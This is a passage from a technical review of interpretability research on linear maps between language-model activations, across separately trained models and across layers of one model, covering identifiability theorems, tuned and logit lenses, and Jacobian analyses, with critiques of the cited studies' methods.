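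Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) tested the theorem in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* by aligning two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from separate training runs. A rotation with one overall scale factor left an average error of 0.150 of the diameter of the activation space, and an unrestricted linear map left 0.131. Allowing a separate gain for each direction therefore helped little, which suggests that the gains are fairly mild, though both maps left a sizeable error.

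### What the theorem requires

The matrices *A* and *B* are invertible only if the differences between unembeddings span the whole activation space, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires more tokens than activation dimensions, and language models have many more. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and around a thousand dimensions.

The two models must also have the same vocabulary, because step 1 compares probabilities for the same tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the models can have different architectures and any number of layers, as long as their final activations have the same width.

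*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the conditions on width and diversity by considering only the part of the final activation that affects the logits. A component at right angles to every unembedding difference changes no probability, so two models with the same outputs can differ there in any way, including nonlinearly. Once that component is projected out, the remaining activations have the same dimension in both models, and an invertible matrix relates them. The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them, such as whether a linear readout can tell English texts from others.

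Under this extension, a model that uses all 2,304 of its dimensions cannot have exactly the same outputs as one that uses all 3,584, because the parts they use differ in dimension. The theorem can hold only approximately for such a pair.

Roeder and colleagues tested how close the activations of real models come to being linearly related. In small image models, the average canonical correlation between two training runs rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each model's activations to between 16 and 768 principal components, then computed canonical correlations for every pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem, although the four models differ in width and in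 their outputs, so no pair strictly meets the theorem's conditions.

### Models with nearly the same outputs

No two separately trained models give identical probabilities. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply a nearly linear relation between the models' final activations depends on how one measures "nearly equal". The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, with each token weighted by the first model's probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their final activations remain far from linearly related.

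One construction starts with a model whose activations form clusters, each pointing towards the unembedding of one label. A second model has the same clusters and unembeddings, but arranged so that different labels are neighbours. Lengthening the unembeddings in both models makes them assign nearly all probability to the same label for each input, so the divergence between their output distributions shrinks, but the clusters stay where they are. With unembeddings of length 3, the divergence was 0.89 and the average canonical correlation between the models' activations was 0.0006. With length 18, the divergence was 0.0001 and the correlation was still only 0.0010.

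This happens because step 2 of the proof uses log-ratios for all tokens, including very unlikely ones. Suppose both models give "cat" a probability of 99.9%, but one gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion. This difference hardly affects the KL divergence, but it makes the log-ratio differ by almost 7 between the models.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers from separate training runs. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the classifiers did not agree closely on individual images (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). Their final activations also had only two dimensions, which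 leaves few ways to arrange ten clusters.

The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues uses a distance that does guarantee a linear relation. Let *d*² be the squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over tokens and averaged over inputs. The average canonical correlation is then at least

1 − *d*²/(*m*μ)

where *m* is the width of the activations and μ is the *m*-th largest variance of one model's logits along their principal directions. The guarantee is weak if the logits barely vary along one of these directions, much as a least-squares map is unreliable where the source barely varies.

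If no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, *d*² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees, at best, that *d*² is below about 230,000.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of the teacher's linear structure, including directions that a linear probe could use to read concepts, than students trained to minimise KL divergence.

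Similar predictions alone therefore do not explain why linear maps fit. Something about training must also favour similar solutions, and network size seems to matter. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on a simple classification task. Wider networks had outputs and activations more similar to one another. Roeder and colleagues' image models showed the same trend.

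### Why the theorem says nothing about middle layers

The proof works because the logits are a linear function of the final activation. An activation from a middle layer passes through more layers first, and those layers can undo any invertible change to it, linear or not. For example, if every entry of a middle activation is cubed and the next layer starts by taking cube roots, the final activations and outputs stay the same, but no linear map turns the old middle activations into the new ones. Real layers could only approximate the cube root, but equal outputs still do not imply that middle layers are linearly related. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues describes the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

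Nelson and colleagues offer a partial answer, which restricts how much the later layers may distort distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, then two models with the same outputs have the same activations at that layer up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

*c*Δ√(2*L* + *L*²)

where *c* and Δ do not depend on the model. With no distortion the match is perfect. But the square root rises quickly, reaching 0.46 when *L* is 0.1 and 1.73 when *L* is 1. Nelson and colleagues checked the prediction on small networks that compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, in which they could control *L*. Pairs of networks with less distortion were easier to align.

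They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in practice, and there is reason to doubt it holds for language models. Two texts on different subjects may have the same likely next word. The model's outputs for them are then almost the same, but their middle-layer activations can differ greatly because they also hold information for later words. The layers between the middle and the output must therefore greatly shrink the distance between the two texts' activations. So if linear maps between middle layers work, the outputs cannot be the main explanation.

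### A shared space of features

The second explanation is that networks converge on similar internal features because they learn from the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. Gorbett and Jana (2026) summarise it in *Ventriloquist LLMs* as the proposal that large models increasingly converge on a shared statistical understanding of the world, with similar geometry across architectures and types of data.

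Similarity scores give some support to this idea. Gorbett and Jana compared text-embedding models from several companies using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical up to rotation and scale, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. However, CKA scores don't explain why the models are similar. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list common representations among the universal behaviours that still need explaining.

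*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* gives the idea a form from which a linear map follows. It concerns models that share a tokenizer and learned from the same or similar data. For each text, let *z* be a vector in a large universal space, made by adding up the directions of all the features active in the text. Each model has room for only part of this space, so it holds a projection of *z*. Apart from offsets, the source activation is *P*ₛ*z* and the target activation is *P*ₜ*z*. The map between them is

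*M* = *P*ₜ*P*ₛ⁺

where *P*ₛ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *P*ₛ. The map lifts the source activation back into the universal space as far as possible, and then projects it into the target's space.

The earlier example with three features has this form, with *z* = (*s*, *u*, *v*). The source activation is (3*s*, *u*) and the target activation is (0.5*s*, 2.4*u* + 3.2*v*). The pseudo-inverse maps the source activation to (*s*, *u*, 0), which the target's projection maps to (0.5*s*, 2.4*u*). The gains are 0.167 and 2.4, the same as with least squares, and the map does not recover *v*.

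The example also reveals a gap in the argument of *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, which derives an exact linear relation from the assumption that both models activate the same features with the same strengths. The example satisfies this assumption, but no exact map exists because the source has discarded *v*. An exact map requires the source to keep everything the target keeps, which a small source generally can't do for a larger target that uses its full width.

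A fitted map can also differ from *P*ₜ*P*ₛ⁺. The two agree in the example because the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. When *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.5, the least-squares gain for *u* rises to 4, while the formula still gives 2.4. If both projections preserved lengths within the subspaces they keep, the singular values of *P*ₜ*P*ₛ⁺ would be the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A singular value of one would then mark a direction that both models keep, and zero would mark a direction that one of them lacks. The singular values of a real fitted map can't be read this way because correlations between features change them.

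The explanation assumes that features are directions and that the two models use the same features to the same degree. An approximately linear relation follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the explanation is only as strong as the evidence for them.

### The dictionary test

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* used sparse autoencoders to test whether two models project the same features. The decoder matrix of a sparse autoencoder is a dictionary in which each row is one feature's direction in activation space. If two models project the same features, a linear map should turn one dictionary into the other. The test used dictionaries for layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each dictionary had 16,384 rows, with 2,304 columns for the smaller model and 3,584 for the larger.

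*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* used least squares to fit a matrix that maps the larger model's rows to the smaller model's. The error, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries, was about 114. The paper describes this as small for matrices of this size, reports much larger errors for random matrices, and concludes that the two feature spaces are close to linearly related.

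A calculation not in the paper suggests otherwise. Suppose every row has length one, a common convention for these dictionaries. The smaller model's matrix then has a squared norm of 16,384 and a norm of 128, so an error of 114 leaves (114/128)², or 79%, of the squared norm unexplained. If the two dictionaries were unrelated, least squares would still have 3,584 coefficients to fit the 16,384 entries in each column. By chance alone, it would explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm and leave 78%, which is an error of about 113. So if the rows do have length one, the reported error is about what two unrelated dictionaries would give.

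The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because the error depends on the scale of the random matrices. Random entries with a variance of one would produce an error of about 5,400 simply because the matrix would have a norm of 6,144. Shuffling the rows of one of the real dictionaries would give a fairer baseline.

A more basic problem is that the test assumes the rows of the two dictionaries are in the same order, although the paper's derivation allows the order to differ between models. Each autoencoder learned its features separately, so there is no reason to expect row 500 in one dictionary to describe the same feature as row 500 in the other. The test would therefore probably fail even if the two models shared every feature, so it provides no real evidence for or against the account. A better test would pair features that are active on the same texts, fit the map on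 some of the pairs, and measure the error on the rest.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the relation is not entirely linear. The paper compares two maps that predict the 9-billion-parameter model's activations at layer 20, one from the smaller model's activations and one from the 16,384 feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder computes from them. The validation loss was 5.94 for the first map and 5.44 for the second. The paper's hypothesis was that mapping from features would work better because recovering the features from an activation may lose information. But the autoencoder computes the feature strengths from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. If both maps were fully trained, the lower loss means that a nonlinear function of the smaller model's activation predicts the larger model's better than a linear one does.

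The choice of layers may have made the linear fit worse, because layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but just under halfway through the larger model's 42. The paper's main evidence, however, is that steering vectors often keep their effects after mapping, which requires the map to be accurate only for those directions.

### Reading one model with another's output head

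Gorbett and Jana tested maps between final layers more directly. The source model runs all its layers on a text, and an affine map converts its final activation. The target model contributes only its output head, which holds its unembeddings and picks the next token. They fitted the maps by ridge regression on 4,000 examples from either MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, or Alpaca, a collection of instructions.

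Gorbett and Jana first ran a simpler test with text-embedding models, whose outputs often feed a linear classifier. They trained a classifier on the target's embeddings and then gave it mapped source embeddings. When they fitted the map on the task's own training texts, accuracy usually fell by only a few points, for example from 94.5% to 93.1% at judging the sentiment of film reviews. When they fitted it on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy fell much further. It was 58–66% at classifying questions, compared with 95–97% for classifiers trained on the target's full data, and 71–86% at classifying news topics, compared with 92–93%. They conclude that the relation between the models is largely independent of the task. Their results support this only in part, since accuracy clearly depended on the text used to fit the map.

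For text generation, they began with 100 MMLU questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Stronger to weaker | Weaker to stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 22 | 49 | 20 |
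| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 | 21 |

Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works much better than the reverse. Gorbett and Jana infer that the source's representations, not the target's output head, limit performance. Much of the asymmetry follows from the experiment's design, because the source does all the computation. No combination of source and target scored higher than the source alone.

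A smaller asymmetry remains after allowing for this. Gemma-3-270M scores below the 25% expected from guessing, so its pairs are hard to interpret. In the other three pairs, mapping from the stronger model to the weaker lowered the score by at most 2 points compared with the source alone, while mapping from the weaker to the stronger lowered it by 6 to 14. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but the larger losses suggest the stronger model's output head uses distinctions that the weaker model's activations lack, like *v* in the example.

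### Tokenizers and model size

Because multiple-choice questions need only one correct letter, Gorbett and Jana also had the combined models answer 100 Alpaca prompts and asked two language models to rate the answers from 1 to 10. They describe 34 pairs of models, but their list of scores has 29. The best pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7 and wrote mostly coherent text, with occasional lapses such as repeating "highly specialized" over and over. Large models on their own scored between 6.5 and 7.1. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own, so combining two models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gave text of about the same quality as that model's. When people rated the systems from 1 to 5, the order was similar, with large models alone averaging 4.5, good combinations 3.0, small models alone 2.5 and poor combinations 1.1.

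The best predictor of success was how similarly the two tokenizers split text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, the quality score had a correlation of 0.898 with the share of matching tokens and 0.822 with the overlap between the two vocabularies. The linear identifiability theorem gives one reason to expect this, because it compares probabilities for the same tokens.

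A linear map can also fit poorly because of how tokens are matched. Gorbett and Jana pair each target token with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end after it. When the target tokenizer splits a word that the source tokenizer keeps whole, the source model has already processed the full word while the target model still has to predict the rest of it. The map then has to relate activations used for different predictions.

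However, the correlation overstates how precisely the match predicts quality. The 18 larger pairs in the list fall into two groups, with 11 scoring 3.90 or more and 7 scoring 1.89 or less. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between these groups. Among the 11 successful pairs, the correlation calculated from the listed scores is only about 0.4.

Tokenizers do not fully explain the scores. In one exception, mapping from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 and the reverse scored 1.86, although the token match is 0.672 in both directions. Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary doesn't explain the lower score either, because Apertus-8B has almost the same vocabulary and mapping into it from Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.94.

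Gorbett and Jana also report that every source model with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave poor results, even with a perfect token match. Mapping from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B, for instance, scored 1.83. But these small sources have at most 1 billion parameters, and the next smallest, which works, has 4 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere in between.

The pattern may come from the difference in size between source and target rather than a threshold in source size, since each small source in the list feeds a target at least eight times as large. The small models' own abilities don't fully explain it, because Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 4.0 on its own to 1.18 when Llama-3-8B's output head was applied to its activations.

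### Do the maps work only at the last layers?

Gorbett and Jana then varied the depth of the map between Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3-8B, which has 32. They used about 1.55 million pairs of tokens from MMLU questions. At a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the models, the combined model answered no questions correctly in either direction. At the second-to-last layer, it answered 67% correctly from Qwen to Llama and none from Llama to Qwen. At the last layer, the figures were 70% and 58%. They conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning inside the models.

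The experiment can't support that conclusion without a further control. The mapped activations appear to go directly to the target's output head, regardless of which layer the map was fitted on. A perfect map from the middle of Qwen would produce Llama's own activation at layer 16, which normally passes through 16 more layers before reaching the output head. The score of zero could therefore come from skipping those layers rather than from the map. Sending Llama's own layer-16 activations to its output head would show how much of the failure is due to the map.

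Results from the second-to-last layer suggest that skipping layers matters. Leaving out one Llama layer lowered the score by 3 points, while leaving out one Qwen layer lowered it from 58% to zero. Gorbett and Jana link this difference to the models' widths, since Llama's activations have 4,096 entries and Qwen's have 3,584. But the last-layer map from Llama to Qwen loses the same number of dimensions and still works. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's last layer makes changes that its output head depends on.

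It is also unclear how well the middle-layer maps fit. Gorbett and Jana report an error of around 10⁻¹² at every depth and say that the middle layers fit their training pairs to machine precision. A map with about 4,000 input dimensions could fit 1.55 million pairs that closely only if the relation between the two models were almost exactly linear. They also report a test loss of about 0.86 for a last-layer map from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B. The 10⁻¹² figure probably measures how accurately the computer solved the regression equations, not how well the map predicted the target.

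Other work has found useful maps well before the last layer. Chen and colleagues' map between two Gemma 2 models, for example, raised the larger model's prediction loss by 39%. Three differences could explain the contrast with Gorbett and Jana's zeros:

- **The path after the map.** In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the mapped activations went through the target's remaining layers.
- **The pair of models.** The two Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer and come from one family, whereas Qwen and Llama differ in both respects.
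- **The measure of success.** Prediction loss rises gradually as a map gets worse, but a model that generates its own text can fail completely after a few bad tokens.

The difference in model family is unlikely to explain the conflict on its own, because *Atlas-Alignment* moved steering vectors from Gemma into several layers of a Llama model with only a modest loss. But steering is an easier test, because the map has to preserve only a few directions and the rest of the target's activation stays in place. The most likely cause of the conflict is the path the activations take after they are mapped. Running mapped Qwen activations through Llama's remaining layers, with the same pair of models and the same questions, would test this.

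## Maps between layers of the same model

Two layers of the same model share a coordinate system because both write to the same residual stream. The target activation is the source activation plus whatever the layers in between have added. Copying the source unchanged can therefore predict the target fairly well, which would not be expected between two separately trained models. A fitted map has to be judged by how much it improves on copying, and that improvement can look very different depending on whether the map predicts the whole activation or only the change.

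### The identity and its correction

A transformer block consists of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Let *x* be the activation before a block and *f* what the block adds, so the target is *y* = *x* + *f*. If *C* is the cross-covariance between *f* and *x*, the cross-covariance between target and source is *K* = *S* + *C*, and the least-squares map is

*M* = *KS*⁻¹ = *I* + *CS*⁻¹

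The second term is the map that least squares would fit to predict the change *f* from *x*. Predicting the whole activation and predicting the change therefore give maps that differ only by the identity and have the same fitting error. That error is compared with the variance of the whole activation in the first case and the variance of the change in the second. Suppose the source has a variance of 99, the block adds a change with a variance of 1, and the change has no linear relation to the source. The best map from source to target is then the identity, which explains 99% of the target's variance but none of the variance of the change.

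With ridge regression, penalizing *M* gives a different map from penalizing *M* − *I*. In poorly determined directions, a penalty on *M* pulls the gain towards zero, which removes those directions from the stream, while a penalty on *M* − *I* pulls it towards one, which leaves them unchanged. The second seems the better default for nearby layers. A low-rank map can't contain the identity. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) sets the rank of its maps between layers to 1% of the model's width, so in a model with 1,600 dimensions the map keeps only 16 directions.

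*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why *y* = *x* + *f* does not imply that each layer is a nearly linear function of the one before. The change *f* depends on *x* through normalisation and the MLP, both nonlinear, so adding a vector at one layer alters everything that later layers add. Writing the output as a sum does not show that it is linear, since even a network without residual connections can be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the rest.

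The identity is also a poor starting point for maps between the earliest layers of some models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) ran random tokens through GPT-2 and found that activations became about 11 times longer between layer 0 and layer 1. Layer 0 was nearly orthogonal to every later layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) replaced each layer of Pythia 6.9B with the identity, one at a time. Only replacing the first layer seriously damaged the model.

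### A linearity score of 0.99

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about maps between layers. Its linearity score is the share of the next layer's total variance that the best linear map explains. The score was close to one at every layer of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models tested, with a headline value of 0.99.

The main qualification, from the same paper, is that the score fell markedly when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's activations from the next layer's to isolate what each block adds. They attribute the high original score partly to the small size of these additions, as in the example with variances of 99 and 1.

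Two features of the score also tend to raise it. It is computed on the same activations used to fit the map, so with fewer tokens than dimensions it would equal one for any pair of layers. It also sums variance over all coordinates, so outlier coordinates that pass through a block unchanged can dominate it. Belrose and colleagues found two outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B that appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer on.

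Making neighbouring layers' activations more similar does not necessarily make the map between them more linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra penalty on the angle between neighbouring layers' activations. The penalty should make the identity a better predictor, but the linearity scores fell. They suspect that the blocks compensated with more nonlinear processing. Fine-tuning, in contrast, raised the linearity score for the change between layers in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.382.

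Later studies have mostly treated the identity separately. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) computes the score with and without the identity for models that process both images and text. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses activations recorded before the residual connection adds the old stream back in, and takes the SVD of least-squares maps fitted between consecutive layers. In GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the number of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, this number stayed high.

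Fu and colleagues interpret the drop as compression of information, but the fitting method could also explain it. Without a ridge penalty, a single inflated gain would raise the threshold that the others must pass to be counted. Repeating the count after rescaling the source and target to unit variance would show how much of the drop remains.

### Jumping to the last layer

Researchers often want to know what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The simplest method, the logit lens, feeds the middle activation straight into the output head, which amounts to using the identity as the map from that layer to the last.

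In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) replaced the identity with a fitted matrix. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 48-layer GPT-2 and picked one random token in each. For each pair of layers, they used least squares without an offset to predict the later activation from the earlier one. On 3,000 other sentences, the fitted maps beat the identity throughout the network. In the early layers, the top prediction from the mapped activation matched the full model's 28–45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the fitted maps' match rate was more than 20 percentage points above the identity's.

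The gap was wider in BERT, which fills in missing words. Yom Din and colleagues judged by hand whether the top five suggestions at each layer suited the sentence. They found that 85.4% of the suggestions from the fitted maps did, compared with 52.8% from the identity map.

These maps act on one token at a time, although the layers they replace also bring in information from other tokens. They can still work because *CS*⁻¹ captures the part of the later additions that is predictable from the source. Yom Din and colleagues also replaced single components of a 24-layer GPT-2 with linear maps, and replacing attention did the least harm. No information moved between tokens after the replacement began, so late attention probably matters little for many of these predictions, at least in single sentences. When they fitted the maps on news and tested them on Wikipedia, or the reverse, GPT-2's agreement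 scores fell by 5.5 and 8%, while BERT's hardly changed.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues looks similar but has a different objective. For each layer, it trains a translator, consisting of a matrix and an offset, and passes the translated activation to the model's own output head. Training minimises the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the model's final prediction, so the translator doesn't have to reproduce the final activation or preserve information that doesn't affect the next-token prediction.

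The offset supplies the average of the vectors that later layers add, which isn't zero, and the matrix corrects for changes in covariance between layers. Without these corrections, the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

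Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity and train it for 250 steps, so a direction with little influence on the prediction may keep a gain near one because training hardly changed that gain. Translators for nearby layers are largely interchangeable. In Pythia 12B, the drop in performance from using one layer's translator at another had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers' covariances, so much of what a translator does seems to be undoing changes in covariance between layers. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on its fine-tuned version, Vicuna 13B.

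Directions that strongly affect a translator's output also tend to strongly affect the model's output. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed each from the model itself. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is better evidence than predictive accuracy that the translator relies on the same directions as the model, though it doesn't show that the translator scales each direction correctly.

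Fitting a full matrix for every component requires many parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that a set of matrices covering about six points per layer would have nearly half as many parameters as the model itself.

### Fitted maps and Jacobians

The Jacobian *J* also gives a matrix between two layers of the same model, and it requires no fitting. It contains the derivative of every target coordinate with respect to every source coordinate, so it describes how a very small change to the source affects the target for one particular input, with everything else held fixed. A fitted map instead describes how the two activations vary together over many inputs.

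In one case the two coincide on average. Suppose the target is a smooth function *f*(*x*) of the source, and the source has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance *S*. Let *p* be its density. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The average Jacobian is the integral of *J*(*x*)*p*(*x*). Integration by parts moves the derivative from *f* to *p*, which turns this into minus the integral of *f*(*x*)∇*p*(*x*)ᵀ, provided *f* grows slowly enough for the boundary terms to vanish.
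2. For a Gaussian, ∇*p*(*x*) = −*S*⁻¹*x* *p*(*x*).
3. Substituting gives the average of *f*(*x*)*x*ᵀ*S*⁻¹, which is *KS*⁻¹, the least-squares map.

Stein's lemma implies that when the inputs are Gaussian, a function's average Jacobian equals its least-squares linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this to interpret average Jacobians as approximate least-squares maps. For example, if the target is *x*³ and *x* is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the average derivative 3*x*² is 3, and the least-squares slope, the average of *x*⁴, is also 3. If *x* is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. The line with slope 1 then fits every observed value exactly, but a small change to *x* changes the target about three times as much as the line's slope implies.

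Real activations are far from Gaussian, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object, because of the outlier coordinates. There is another obstacle. A target activation depends on other tokens as well as on the source. Even if all of these were jointly Gaussian, the fitted map would be

*M* = *J*₁ + *J*₂*DS*⁻¹

where *J*₁ is the average Jacobian for the source, *J*₂ is the one for the other tokens' activations, and *D* is the cross-covariance between those activations and the source. If an earlier token supplies an answer and the source merely correlates with it, the fitted map gives the source credit for the answer but the Jacobian doesn't.

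*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a related criticism of the tuned lens, made by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in 2026. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the average Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that this matrix is computed from the model's own derivatives, not trained on a decoding objective.

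Averaging Jacobians across contexts gives the resulting matrix structure that the individual Jacobians lack. If a block turned a direction 90 degrees to the left in half the contexts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half, each Jacobian would have a gain of one for that direction, but their average would have a gain of zero. Ostrow and colleagues show that the average Jacobian's response to a direction is the product of three numbers: the typical size of the response, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. None of these depends on how much the activations vary along the direction, so a main direction of the average Jacobian may explain almost none of their variance.

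A Jacobian also includes responses to changes that real activations never undergo. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) therefore projects each Jacobian onto the directions in which activations vary locally, then averages the results.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes a "detached Jacobian", which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. For the function *x*·sigmoid(*x*) at *x* = 2, the constant factor is sigmoid(2), or about 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the function's output, 1.76. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the detached matrices reproduce the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for the input used to compute them. This is weak evidence of linearity, because some matrix always maps a given nonzero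 vector to any other vector, and how much the matrices change between inputs matters more.

### The Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. OLMo 3 7B has public checkpoints from before and during training. They summarise each layer with two main numbers. The condition number is the largest gain divided by the smallest. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions with the highest gains and their 64 output directions. It equals one when the block stretches these directions without moving them elsewhere, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

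| Layers | Condition number, Llama | Self-alignment, Llama | Self-alignment, untrained OLMo | Self-alignment, trained OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–4) | about 10⁶ | about 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Middle (5–19) | 10² to 10³ | rising | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Late (20–31) | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | about 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The late rise in self-alignment comes mostly from the identity. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The Frobenius norm of the correction, *J* − *I*, relative to that of *J* fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. If the diagonal of the correction averages zero, the correction is about 3.6 times as large as the identity in early layers and 0.6 times as large in late ones. The linearity score can still be near one with a correction this large, because the score weights each direction by its variance,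 while the Frobenius norm weights all directions equally.

In the untrained OLMo model, the maps beyond the first layer are nearly symmetric with eigenvalues close to one, so the blocks barely alter the residual stream. Training moves the maps in the early and middle layers furthest from the identity. Only OLMo has an untrained baseline, so this comparison can't show directly how much of Llama's pattern is learned.

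Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers near-pure rotators, which is misleading because a rotation has a condition number of one, not a million. They also stress that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, a sign of turning as well as stretching. But roughly 99% would be complex without any training, since a random matrix of this size has only about 50 real eigenvalues out of 4,096.

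They also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to trace a small change through the whole model. The effective rank, which measures how many directions share most of the squared gain, was about 436 for Llama's last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks. For OLMo's full stack it was 326 before training and about 42 after, an eightfold drop. The paper's figure of "two orders of magnitude" fits only a comparison with the untrained last block. A direction with a modest gain can still carry information even though it adds little to the effective rank next to one with a huge gain, so the Llama result doesn't support their conclusion that about seven input directions survive.

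The main limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through an isolated block as if it were the only token. The token then attends entirely to itself, which the last token of a real passage rarely does. The Jacobians therefore omit every effect that passes through other tokens, and they probably exaggerate the effect of the token's attention to itself. Recomputing a sample of them with the full passage would show which of the three regimes still appear.

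### Do Jacobians agree across inputs?

An average Jacobian is a good summary of a layer only if the individual Jacobians resemble one another. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their score runs from zero to one and measures how well the main output directions of two Jacobians align, giving more weight to higher gains. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

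The score ignores input directions, so two Jacobians with different input directions but the same output directions would still score as similar. The baseline was random orthogonal matrices, which have neither an identity component nor a few dominant gains, so part of the agreement could come from outlier coordinates that dominate every Jacobian at a layer. Skifstad and colleagues do have evidence that the agreement is useful in practice. They computed steering corrections from one set of Jacobians per model and reused them on new prompts, which cut toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%.

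Agreement over one layer doesn't guarantee agreement over many, since small differences can compound. Ostrow and colleagues studied Jacobians of the map from a middle layer to the last layer in four models, and found that the average Jacobian's gains could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. Average Jacobians are therefore safest to use across a single early or late block. They are least representative over long jumps from the middle of a model, which is where researchers most want to use them.

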